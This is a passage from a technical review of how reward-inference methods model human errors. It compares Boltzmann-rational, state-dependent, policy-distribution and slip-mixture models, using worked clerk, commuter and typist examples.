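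Ghosal and colleagues also showed that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the demonstrator makes a choice worth d less than the best one. The model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βd) under the true reward function, so the learner's support for that function falls exponentially as β rises. Setting β too low just makes the learner more cautious. With the clerk's ten records, the odds in favour of the wrong folder are 55 to 1 at β = 2, but only 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.2.

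They then tried the method on seven people, who steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of paths. Each person did both tasks for five known reward functions, and the researchers fitted β on four and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations, which were hard to give, but mattered less for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since there were only seven people and the experimenters could tell them which reward function to pursue.

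Fitting β would not stop the learner from overvaluing contracts relative to invoices when the clerk misfiles 30 per cent of invoices but only 5 per cent of equally important contracts. If the clerk handles equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 17.5 per cent, which gives a β of 1.55. The learner then estimates the value of a correctly filed invoice at 0.55 and that of a correctly filed contract at 1.90. The contract still seems about three and a half times as valuable, because changing β rescales every estimate by the same factor.

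### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a slightly wrong model of a person gives a very wrong reward. This matters because no model of a person will be perfect.

Hong and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a number between 0 and 1, who may prefer high numbers or low ones. The person behaves as the learner's model predicts, except that if they prefer low numbers, they also greatly overrate a tiny range around 1. The learner sees them choose 1 and infers that they prefer high numbers. If they actually prefer low numbers, this inference is the reverse of the truth, even though the range can be so narrow that the model is almost exactly right about them. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to match the very choice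 the learner happened to see. The example also represents strong habits poorly, because a habit that dominates a record makes the person's behaviour very different from what the model predicts.

Their more hopeful result applies when the probabilities of actions change smoothly with the reward. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Under this condition,

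expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person meets. It is zero if the probabilities agree. The constant c measures the curvature of an action's log-probability as a function of the reward.

To check the bound for the clerk, suppose the true advantage of folder B is 1, and the learner assumes β = 2 and considers advantages between −1 and 1. Then c is 0.42.

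| Share of records filed in A | Divergence | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.65 | 1.76 | 1.20 |

The learner gets the preference backwards only if its error is greater than 1. The bound therefore rules out a reversal when the clerk slips 15 or 30 per cent of the time, but not at 60 per cent, where the learner does reverse it. The theorem also requires the clerk's own behaviour to meet the smoothness condition. A habit that diverts a fixed share of records regardless of the stakes violates this condition, though the bound still holds in all three rows.

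Hong and colleagues also derived bounds for particular biases, but these are very loose. For a demonstrator with false beliefs about what actions do, the divergence is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² times the error in those beliefs. In their own grid tasks, which had five actions, a goal worth 3 and a γ of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000. In their simulations, the error in the reward grew steadily with the divergence and never jumped, which is better evidence that small errors in the model of the demonstrator lead to small errors in the reward.

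Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their play. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play would put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gradually mixed it into the learner's model. The more closely the model matched the players, the more accurate the inferred position became. The experiment shows that a better model of the player improves inference, but not how to get one, because the improved model was partly a copy of the behaviour being interpreted.

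### What the standard models tolerate

The 2022 theorems of Skalse and Abate cover the Boltzmann-rational model, the optimal demonstrator, and maximum causal entropy, a relative of Ziebart's path model. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a weighted bonus for varied behaviour.

| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the learner must find the best policies | Errors it tolerates if the learner must rank all policies |
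| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | None | None, and even a correct model is not enough |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided the best action is always the most common | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple rule | A wrong weight |

The Boltzmann-rational model therefore tolerates error best of the three, which is a reason to keep using it when slips are rare. But all three need accurate assumptions about how much the demonstrator discounts the future and what each action does. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that even a tiny error in either can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

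The discount result comes from an ambiguity in the reward. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ does not change how the demonstrator behaves, because the additions along any path cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. But they cancel only if γ is the demonstrator's discount factor. If that is 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.96, a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left at each step, and Φ can be arbitrarily large.

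This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who proved that a small error in γ has a limited effect. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, while Skalse and Abate let the learner choose any function that fits. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is usually false. They also point out that squared distance can mislead, since a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank every policy in opposite orders. These are fair objections to a general guarantee, but they have less force for a learner that estimates only one number, such as the position of a landing pad, because it cannot add a large Φ.

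The result about what actions do is the most relevant to mode errors. The typist who deleted a manuscript expected "e" to insert an "e". A learner that assumes the typist knew the editor was in command mode is wrong about what the typist expected each key to do. This error is large because the expected and actual effects of the key have nothing in common, though it is small on average if the typist usually has the mode right.

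### From planning biases to slips

None of these experiments separated capture or mode errors from other errors, though the seven people in Ghosal's study and the ten Lunar Lander players may have made some. Each simulated demonstrator also kept the same bias throughout a task, whereas a person may slip when hurrying but not a minute later.

The finding that an approximate model can be enough probably carries over to capture errors, as long as the model doesn't underestimate the habit too much. Suppose the clerk wants B, but habit diverts 55 per cent of records to A regardless of preference, and the clerk otherwise chooses with β = 2. About six records in ten then end up in A. If the learner's model sets the diversion rate at 30 per cent, those ten records give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of B, which is correct. If it sets the rate at 10 per cent, they give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A.

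The finding that errors can make behaviour more informative mostly does not apply to these slips. The short-sighted driver revealed more because their actions depended more on what they wanted. When habit takes over, the clerk uses folder A whichever folder they want, so that record contains no information about their preference. Even a learner with a perfect model of the habit would learn less from this clerk than from a clerk without the habit.

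The method Shah and colleagues used to learn the bias from data would also need changes. It assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks, and it describes a task only by its layout and rewards. The clerk's error rate depends on years of practice and perhaps on the deadline, neither of which is in that description. Knowing the reward in some tasks would still help, but people might slip less in a test than at work.

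Later research has mostly continued to study planning biases and false beliefs. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies biases in what people attend to, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies how far ahead they look in different situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier attempts to model human error assumed a policy that stays fixed over time. Their own work drops that assumption because it models people who are still learning.

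*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a newer guarantee for imperfect demonstrators. It covers anyone who behaves as if they had a reward function close to the true one, including someone whose β differs slightly from the assumed value. The inferred reward can then be used in new environments, with an added loss equal to the demonstrator's own loss. More demonstrations do not remove this added loss. A clerk who usually files in the wrong folder would fall outside the guarantee, because the reward that best explains the records is higher for the wrong folder.

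A limited search found no experiments that tested reward inference on capture or mode errors. The closest work comes from neighbouring fields. *HelpMeOut* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for systems that monitor household tasks for errors, such as using the wrong object or tool. It draws on clinical research that attributes some wrong actions to a failure to suppress competing schemas, especially when a person moves from one part of a task to the next. This explanation resembles Norman's account of capture, but the benchmark does not test whether a system can infer what the person wants.

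*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) comes closer to supplying the data such an experiment would need. It records people thinking aloud while they play unfamiliar games, and labels an input as an execution error when it differs from what the player meant to do. False beliefs about the game and failed plans have separate labels. Researchers could give a reward learner only the key presses, then check the preferences it infers against what the players said they were trying to do.

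## Letting error rates vary by state and errors persist over time

No single β can fit a clerk who misfiles 30 per cent of invoices but only 5 per cent of equally important contracts. Researchers have tried giving each situation its own β and, more drastically, dropping the assumption that each error is independent of the last. Only the second change lets a model predict that someone will keep choosing the worse option.

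### A separate β for each state

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant β with a function β(s). For a single choice, the Boltzmann-rational model becomes

P(a | s) = exp(β(s)Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β(s)Q(s, a′))

A β of 0.85 for invoices and 2.94 for contracts now reproduces both of the clerk's error rates, with each correct filing worth 1.

But, as with a single β, the learner can infer only the product of β(s) and the value at stake. The clerk's records fit equally well if β is 2 throughout and filing a contract correctly is worth three and a half times as much as filing an invoice correctly. Lerner acknowledges that with one person's data the two sets of parameters are redundant, and nothing in the data identifies which is the reward and which is competence. He therefore assumes data from several people who share a goal but differ in skill.

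That helps only partly. If a second clerk misfiles 12 per cent of invoices, the learner can infer that this clerk is more than twice as reliable with invoices as the first. It still can't determine how much an invoice matters, because a higher value and a lower β for both clerks would fit the data equally well. Separating value from β requires something else that links β in one situation to β in another.

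Lerner's paper is a proposal with very little supporting evidence. In a small grid world, he generated behaviour from the model and recovered the parameters "pretty well", but did not compile systematic results. He also planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game, but did not run them.

### Estimating who is skilled, and where

Imitation learning, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward, has gone further with the same idea. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person i an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1 in each state. With n actions available, the person's behaviour is

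P(a | s, i) = ρ(s, i) × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ(s, i)) / n

where π* is the best policy. This is the epsilon-noise model with ε = 1 − ρ, except that ε now depends on the person and the state. The system has to know who gave each demonstration, but nobody tells it who is good. It learns the policy and the expertise levels together.

The method outperformed the alternatives in 21 of 23 settings. Trained on recordings of six people steering a robot arm to put a nut on a peg, it succeeded about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the strongest alternative. When the researchers sorted chess players into five groups by rating, the estimated expertise rose with rating, from 0.921 in the lowest group to 0.933 in the highest.

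However, expertise varied by state in only one of the four sets of experiments. In the other three, letting the model's expertise vary by state did not improve performance. The exception was a simulation with three tasks in a row: unlocking a door, crossing lava and walking through an empty room. Each of the three demonstrators was an expert at one task and acted partly at random in the other two.

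| Chance of acting well outside one's own task | Average reward, best demonstrator | Average reward, learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The learned policy combined the three people's strengths when their skills differed greatly, and did slightly worse than the best of them when all three were competent. The simulated errors were uniformly random, as the model assumes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the model handles habitual errors.

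Knowing who made each choice can still keep a learner from mistaking a habit for a preference if some people lack the habit. Suppose a new clerk files 95 of 100 records in folder B, the right one, while each of several veterans files 60 of 100 in A. A learner that pools all the records will favour A once there are five veterans. A learner that estimates each clerk's expertise will favour B even with 24 veterans, because the veterans' choices look almost random and so support A only weakly, while the new clerk's are very hard to explain as random. This protection weakens quickly as the habit gets stronger. If the veterans file 80 of 100 records in A, three of them are enough to outweigh the new clerk.

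### Why the worse action never becomes the more likely one

Both methods let the error rate rise as high as pure chance, and no higher. Suppose B is the better folder in situation s, so that Q(s, A) is less than Q(s, B). Dividing the two probabilities in the Boltzmann formula gives

P(A | s) / P(B | s) = exp(β(s) × (Q(s, A) − Q(s, B)))

The difference in value is negative and β(s) is zero or more, so the exponent cannot be positive and the ratio cannot exceed 1. The ratio equals 1 only when β(s) is zero. With two folders, the model therefore can never give A a probability above one half.

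For the clerk who files six of ten records in A, the probability of those ten choices is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, where p is the probability of choosing A. This expression increases until p reaches 0.6, but p cannot exceed 0.5 under the true reward, so the best fit is p = 0.5, which means β(s) = 0. At that value, every record has the same probability whatever the clerk wants, so records from that situation don't affect what the learner infers about the reward.

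With more folders, the fitted β(s) can be above zero. If there are five folders and the clerk uses only A and B, in the same proportions, the fitted β(s) is 0.98, because the clerk avoids the other three. The model then gives B its observed 40 per cent but gives A only 15 per cent.

The expertise model has the same limit. It mixes the best policy with uniform choice, so a wrong action can never be more likely than the best one.

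This limit is part of what defines the Boltzmann model. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) derives the formula from a short list of axioms, one of which is that a better action always has a higher probability. He calls this axiom a minimal condition of rationality, but he means the axioms as rules for designing agents, not as a description of people.

A negative β(s) would avoid the limit. A value of −0.41 reproduces the clerk's error rate of six in ten, but it describes someone who is trying to misfile records and would do so more often if the records mattered more. Allowing negative values also lets the learner reverse the signs of both the reward and β without changing any prediction.

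Lerner's own formula can also make the worse option the more likely one, because it applies β(s) to the cost of each state along a path rather than to the choice between actions. Suppose driving through a town costs 3 and the bypass costs 2, and β is 0.5 in the town and 1 on the bypass. The weights are exp(−1.5) and exp(−2), so the model gives the worse route a probability of 62 per cent. But the low β now acts as a discount on the town's cost, so the model describes a driver who makes the mistake of underrating the delay, rather than one who slips.

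### When ignoring a situation is safe

A β(s) of zero is often a sensible default. Suppose the clerk files 100 records, 80 of them in a hurry. The clerk puts 52 of the hurried records in A and 19 of the 20 unhurried ones in B. Since 53 records are in A overall, a learner that fits one β to all of them slightly favours A, at odds of 1.2 to 1. A learner that fits one preference to all the records but a separate β to the hurried and unhurried ones favours B at odds of about 500 to 1, because it treats the hurried records as noise and relies on the others.

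This works only if the clerk wants the same thing in both situations and the learner has enough records from the calmer one. If the reward can depend on hurry, the learner has no reason to infer β = 0, because a preference for A when hurried fits those 80 records better than random choice does.

Even when the default is safe, it wastes evidence. Return to the clerk who puts six of ten records in A because habit diverts 55 per cent of them. A learner with an exact model of the habit would get odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of B. With β(s) = 0, the odds stay at 1 to 1. The learner also can't predict which folder a hurried clerk will reach for, so an assistant built on it could not watch for the slip. (Getting that information back requires a model of which wrong action the habit produces.)

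### Errors that lean one way

Several newer methods allow a demonstrator's errors to favor particular actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) adapts the earlier imitation method to reward inference. Each person has a single β for all states and a personal bias, a deviation from the reward everyone shares. The bias can make the wrong action look better to that person, so the model can fit a clerk who usually chooses A.

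In a grid world with groups of five simulated demonstrators, the policies the method learned did 30.3 per cent better on average than those from maximum entropy inference. But the researchers drew each demonstrator's bias independently from a distribution centred on zero, so the biases tended to cancel. Clerks trained on the same filing system would share a habit, which would not cancel and would end up in the shared reward. The basic formula also lets the learner explain everything by personal biases and leave the shared reward at zero, so the practical version penalises large biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani offer no guarantee of recovering the true reward, and they examined the recovered reward only in the grid world.

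*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that bad actions are random. It models every demonstrator as a mixture of the same two policies, one good and one bad, in different proportions. The bad policy can favour a particular wrong action. The system learns to predict which demonstrator produced each action, and uses the differences between demonstrators to separate the two policies. On simulated control tasks, it performed nearly as well as methods trained only on good demonstrations, even when no demonstrator followed the good policy more than 15 per cent of the time.

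In the filing example, the system could learn from the records that A is typical of veterans and B of the new clerk, but not which of the two is correct, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" explains the data equally well. More records would not resolve this, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert about at least one example.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* lets a person's competence vary with how far ahead they look. It learns one reward and several policies that look different numbers of steps ahead, then estimates the person's foresight from each state. A short-sighted policy can prefer the worse action, so the limit on β(s) doesn't apply. In new episodes of a road-crossing game with 52 participants, the method's top prediction was right 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method that assumes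 unlimited foresight. In a highway game with 47 participants, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent. These are large improvements in prediction, but they don't establish that the inferred reward is more accurate. The model also doesn't help with the clerk, who doesn't need to look ahead to choose a folder.

Skill can vary over time as well as by state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β but whose reward estimates start out wrong and improve with experience. Early on, this person may choose the worse action more often than the better one. If the estimates improve fast enough, a learner that knows β can still recover the actions' relative values from how often the person has chosen each, because the early errors make up a shrinking share of all the choices.

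That describes a habit that fades after the rule changes. Participants in the remapping experiment learned the new keys but went back to the old ones when they had to hurry. If people keep having to hurry, they keep making these errors, and the share of errors doesn't shrink over time.

### Choosing a whole policy

All the models of a fixed demonstrator so far treat each choice as a fresh draw. The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan introduced, changes this by applying the exponential rule to whole policies:

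P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. In effect, the person draws a policy once and sticks to it. Better policies are more probable, but a person who has drawn a slightly bad one will repeat its errors. An observer can therefore infer the policy from past actions and use it to predict later ones.

The commuter keeps taking route A although B is better. In a simplified version with invented numbers, B is worth 2 a day, A 1 and C nothing. The commuter takes a usual route 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. J is the average daily reward, and β is 2.

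| Days observed, all on route A | Chance of A the next day, Boltzmann | Chance of A the next day, policy distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12% | 18% |
| 1 | 12% | 70% |
| 2 | 12% | 89% |
| 4 | 12% | 90% |

With the reward known, the policy distribution starts close to the Boltzmann model but adapts after a day or two.

Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current state and a set of random numbers, with each set producing a different policy. Training favoured policies that earned a high reward and differed from one another. To predict a particular person's actions, they simulated 50,000 players with policies from this network, then trained a second network on those games to guess the next action from the earlier ones.

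The researchers choose a setting that controls how persistent the simulated players are. At a low value, each policy nearly always takes the same action in the same state. This low value predicted real people better than a higher one, which supports the assumption that people repeat themselves.

### The cooking game

The main test used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and cook and deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan had several models predict each player's next action in recordings of human pairs playing in three kitchens. Each game lasted about three minutes.

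The Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. Although the policy distribution had no data on human play before the game began, it did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games in the same kitchens. Each kitchen had one situation in which the player made the same poor move several times. The policy distribution learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

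The comparison with random guessing makes the Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well just by predicting that people would stand still. This is why a version of the policy distribution that didn't use the reward scored almost as well as the full one. When the researchers left out the "stay" actions, the version without the reward did badly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the full policy distribution still beat both. It predicted the remaining actions correctly slightly less often than the imitation model did.

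Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cooperate with players drawn from each model, then tested the partners with a simulated person. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, giving partners a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, so the cooperation results don't show any benefit from adapting to an individual's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are harder to train.

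### Persistence without a known reward

In all these tests, the researchers gave the model the players' goals. This ruled out a different preference, so any repeated deviation had to be some kind of error. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. It would make the same prediction for tomorrow whether a commuter takes route A out of habit or because they wrongly believe it is quicker.

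If the reward is unknown, allowing for persistent errors at least stops the learner from becoming overconfident. Suppose the learner in the commuter example also considers the possibility that the values of A and B are swapped. Under the Boltzmann model, each day on route A multiplies the odds that the commuter prefers A by e², or 7.4, so they reach about 3,000 to 1 after four days and keep growing. Under the policy distribution, the odds are 4.2 to 1 after one day and never rise above 5.5 to 1, because once it is clear that A is the usual route, further trips add no information about why the commuter takes it.

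This model handles slips better, but it still treats them as evidence of a preference. The ceiling on that evidence rises with β. The model also fits slips with serious consequences poorly, because a policy's prior probability falls exponentially with the reward it loses. A persistent slip that loses a lot of reward therefore again looks more like a preference.

Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't infer the reward from behaviour. They expect their more accurate model to infer rewards better, but they left that to future work. This is reasonable, although better predictions of behaviour do not always lead to a better inferred reward. Lerner planned to compare the policy distribution with a state-dependent β on the Overcooked recordings but did not run that experiment. No published study seems to have used the policy distribution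 to infer an unknown reward from human play. Overcooked would suit such a test, because the experimenters set the goal and could hide it from the learner.

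## Models that say which wrong action a slip produces

The policy distribution can predict that a commuter will take route A, but only once it has been fitted to trips where the commuter did so. Research on slips allows more specific predictions in advance. A clerk who slips out of habit will use folder A, and a typist who misreads the mode will press the keys that are right for the other mode. If a learner's demonstrator model includes these predictions, the learner can explain a record in folder A as either a habitual slip or a preference.

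### Mixing intended actions with slips

One way to build such a model is to treat each action as either intended or the product of one kind of slip:

P(a | s, c, R) = (1 − Σ ρk(c)) × π(a | s, R) + Σ ρk(c) × σk(a | s, c, R)

Both sums run over the kinds of slip, k. The context c covers circumstances such as a deadline or a recent change of mode, and ρk(c) is the probability of slip k in that context. The policy π describes what the person does when acting on the goal, and it can be the Boltzmann-rational model. The distribution σk gives the probability of each action when slip k occurs.

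The epsilon-noise model is the simplest case. It has one kind of slip, which occurs at a constant rate and is equally likely to produce any action. The extensions all have precedents in psychology or robotics, but no published reward learner seems to combine them, so the full model is an untested proposal.

The slip rates have to vary with context without adding up to more than 1. A logistic function with several outcomes does this:

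ρk(c) = exp(zk(c)) / (1 + Σ exp(zj(c)))

Each score z is a weighted sum of features of the context. For the clerk, who makes only capture errors, an invented score might be z = −4.6 + 2.2 × habit + 2.8 × habit × hurry, where habit and hurry are each 0 or 1.

| Circumstances | Score | Capture rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No old habit | −4.6 | 1% |
| Old habit, no hurry | −2.4 | 8% |
| Old habit, deadline near | 0.4 | 60% |

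The last term multiplies habit by hurry because a deadline cannot trigger a habit the clerk doesn't have. If the score added the two instead, it would predict that a hurried clerk with no old habit makes capture errors 14 per cent of the time. Predicting mode errors takes other features, such as the time since the last mode change and whether the user has to hold down a pedal.

In the preparation-time model, capture errors are rare when people have almost no time to prepare, peak as they get more, and then become rare again. A logistic function can't fit this pattern because it can only rise or only fall as time pressure increases. If a record shows how long the person had to prepare, the preparation-time model's formula would be a better choice for capture errors.

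### What each kind of slip would produce

For capture errors, σ puts all its probability on the practised action. If the person has several habits that fit the situation, σ can divide the probability among them according to how often the person has performed each. The reward function R does not appear in σ, because a clerk who makes a capture error uses folder A whichever folder they want.

For mode errors, the person does what would be best in the mode they believe in:

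σ(a | s, c, R) = Σ b(m′ | c) × π(a | s, m′, R)

The sum runs over the modes m′ that the device is not in, and b(m′ | c) is the probability that someone who is wrong about the mode believes it is m′. This distribution does depend on R. If a user who has just poured water pushes the joystick forward while the arm is still in wrist mode, the pitcher tilts, but the push is good evidence that the user wanted to move the pitcher forward. A mode error can therefore reveal as much about a person's wishes as a correct action, as long as the learner interprets it in the mode the person believed the device was in.

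Mode errors also tend to last more than one action. The typist who wanted to insert "edit" entered three destructive commands, "e", "d" and "i". Suppose the typist misreads the mode 2 per cent of the time. If a learner treats each keystroke as an independent slip, it calculates the probability of all three as 0.02³, or eight in a million. The actual probability is 2 per cent, because the typist misread the mode once and kept typing.

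The difference can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the typist wants to keep the manuscript and insert "edit", and assumes that anyone who wanted to clear the document would press the same keys. If it treats each keystroke as a separate slip, the odds become 125 to 1 that the typist wanted to clear the document. If it treats the keystrokes as the result of one lasting slip, the odds are still 20 to 1 that the typist wanted to keep it. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for whether a slip is still in progress, and a probability at each step that the person notices it. The same applies to the drive home without fish, which continues long after the missed turning.

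For description errors, the person does the intended thing to the wrong object. The learner needs a confusion table C(o′ | o), which gives the probability that someone who makes this slip picks object o′ when they meant o. The probability of doing v to the wrong object is then

σ(v on o′ | s, R) = Σ C(o′ | o) × π(v on o | s, R)

with the sum over the objects the person might have meant. Take the table that holds a glass, a coffee cup and three other containers, and suppose that someone who wants juice in the glass misses it 8 per cent of the time. In an invented confusion table, 90 per cent of these slips go to the coffee cup and 2 per cent to the sugar bowl.

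| Where the juice goes | Odds that the person wanted it there, epsilon noise | Odds with the confusion table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee cup | 46 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Sugar bowl | 46 to 1 | 575 to 1 |

These odds assume that the learner initially considers each wish equally likely. Knowing which objects people confuse weakens the evidence from some apparent errors and strengthens it from others. If people rarely confuse sugar bowls with drinking glasses, for example, someone who pours juice into a sugar bowl probably has a reason.

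Gopinath and colleagues came closest to measuring such a table, in their experiment with a robot that people controlled by sipping and puffing through a straw. Their model has three levels: the robot action a that the user wants, the breath i that the user means to produce, and the breath m that the sensor measures. The chance of a measured breath is

P(m | a) = Σ P(m | i) × P(i | a)

The second factor captures how well the user remembers the controls, so errors there can be mistakes rather than slips. The first captures slips in producing the breath. Suppose a soft puff moves the robot and a hard puff changes its mode. If 15 per cent of intended soft puffs and 90 per cent of intended hard puffs register as hard, and the user has a 95 per cent chance of wanting to move at this point, there is a 76 per cent chance that a measured hard puff was meant to be soft.

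The system intervened only when it had fairly high confidence that the user had meant a different command. Replacing the command worked better than blocking it. Blocking made people slower than they were with no help, probably because they had to work out what they had done wrong. Each task required five mode changes, but people without help made up to three times as many. However, the robot had to follow a set path, so the system had to infer only which command the user meant, not the user's goal.

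### The clerk's records again

The clerk filed six of ten records in folder A, and the Boltzmann learner computed odds of 55 to 1 that the clerk wanted A. Now suppose the learner uses a model in which habit captures 60 per cent of these filings and the clerk otherwise chooses with β = 2.

If the clerk wants B, a record goes into A with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12, or 0.65. If the clerk wants A, the probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.88, or 0.95. Each record in A is only 1.47 times as probable if the clerk wants A. A record in B can't come from the habit, so it still favours B by a factor of 7.4, as before. The six records in A multiply the odds for A by about 10, and the four in B multiply the odds for B by about 2,980. Overall, the odds are 295 to 1 that the clerk wants B.

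The learner can also estimate which records were slips. If the clerk wants B, a record in A came from the habit with probability 0.6/0.65, or 0.93, and from the ordinary noise in the Boltzmann part of the model with probability 0.07.

| Records filed in A | Boltzmann model without slips | Mixture with a capture rate of 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 10 | 55 to 1 for A | 295 to 1 for B |
| 8 of 10 | 160,000 to 1 for A | 2.5 to 1 for B |
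| 9 of 10 | 9 million to 1 for A | 4.3 to 1 for A |
| 10 of 10 | 500 million to 1 for A | 47 to 1 for A |

When the capture rate is fixed, a learner that models slips can't attribute every unexpected action to a slip, as the last two rows show. A clerk who wanted B would still sometimes use B despite the habit, so once more than about 84 per cent of the records are in A, the learner infers that the clerk wants A. All of this assumes that the capture rate is known, but a learner would usually have to estimate it.

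### Habit as a prior

Another approach multiplies the Boltzmann weights by how often the person takes each action in general:

P(a | s) ∝ P₀(a) × exp(βQ(s, a))

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) explains why people might behave this way. Responding differently to every situation takes memory. The paper measures this memory demand by the mutual information between situations and actions, which is zero if a person does the same thing in every situation. The formula describes the policy that earns the most reward within a given limit on that information. P₀(a) is then the person's overall frequency of action a, and a tighter limit means a smaller β.

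Like the mixture, this habit prior can make the worse action more common than the better one, which no state-dependent β can do. If P₀ gives folder A a probability of 92 per cent, and B is better by 1, a clerk uses A about 60 per cent of the time at β = 2 and about 80 per cent at β = 1. Lowering β therefore moves the clerk towards the habit, which is a more realistic effect of hurry than the move towards random choice in the plain Boltzmann model.

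Lai and Gershman tested the theory online with 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one condition, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, so people pressed its key more. When they got the other two pictures wrong, they pressed that key more often than the other wrong key, although both were equally likely to earn a reward. In another test, two pictures shared a best key and the third had its own. When people had one second to respond instead of two, they pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, but not the first two pictures' second-best key.

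These results are direct evidence against the assumption that equally bad actions are equally likely. The effects were small, between about 0.15 and 0.35 standard deviations, and it isn't clear that the errors were slips. People were still learning the keys, and someone who doesn't know the answer may sensibly guess the most common one. P₀ also reflected how often people had pressed each key in the task, rather than a habit from years of practice. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, a later experiment with more actions, most people earned close to the maximum the theory allows for the complexity of their behaviour. But 13 earned far less than they would have by always choosing a safe action, so the theory doesn't fit everyone.

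### Do costly slips become rarer?

The habit prior and the mixture make different predictions when more is at stake. In the table below, both use β = 2. The habit prior gives A a probability of 92 per cent, and in the mixture habit captures 55 per cent of the records. With these values, the two predictions agree when choosing the wrong folder loses 1 unit.

| Value lost by using A | Share filed in A, habit prior | Share filed in A, mixture |
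| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92% | 78% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 17% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 55% |

The habit prior trades off value against habit at every choice, so a large enough loss always outweighs the habit. In the mixture, a captured clerk doesn't weigh the loss at all. Misfiling a vital record is therefore almost impossible under the habit prior but quite normal under the mixture.

The choice of model also affects how confident a learner becomes from the same records. With six of ten records in A, the mixture gives odds of about 200 to 1 that the clerk wants B, while the habit prior gives about 61,000 to 1. Under the habit prior, a clerk needs a strong preference to overcome a strong habit, so each record in B multiplies the odds by 33 instead of 7.4. Both learners get the right answer, but the one using the habit prior would be badly overconfident if the mixture described people better.

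The habit prior also has the Boltzmann model's problem with single disasters, because it makes a very harmful slip extremely improbable. In the mixture, the slip rate stops that probability from falling so low. If a typist misreads the mode 2 per cent of the time and then always presses the destructive key, that keystroke can raise the odds that the typist wanted the result by a factor of 50 at most, however much the typist loses.

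People do seem to slip less when errors matter. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, cite earlier research finding that people make more typos when they feel free to leave errors in the text than when they are trying to avoid them. This fits the habit prior, but it does not refute the mixture. People who care about typos can slow down and check, which lowers the slip rate before any particular slip happens, and the mixture can represent that by adding the stakes to the context c. The two models disagree about whether how bad a specific wrong action would be still influences a person who is about to take it.

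An adapted version of the remapping experiment could test this. After people had practised the old keys and learned the new ones, they would lose 1, 2 or 4 points for pressing the old key for a swapped symbol. The four tones would fix how long people had to prepare, so they couldn't respond to higher stakes by slowing down. On some trials they would learn the stakes several seconds before the symbol appeared, and on others only when it appeared.

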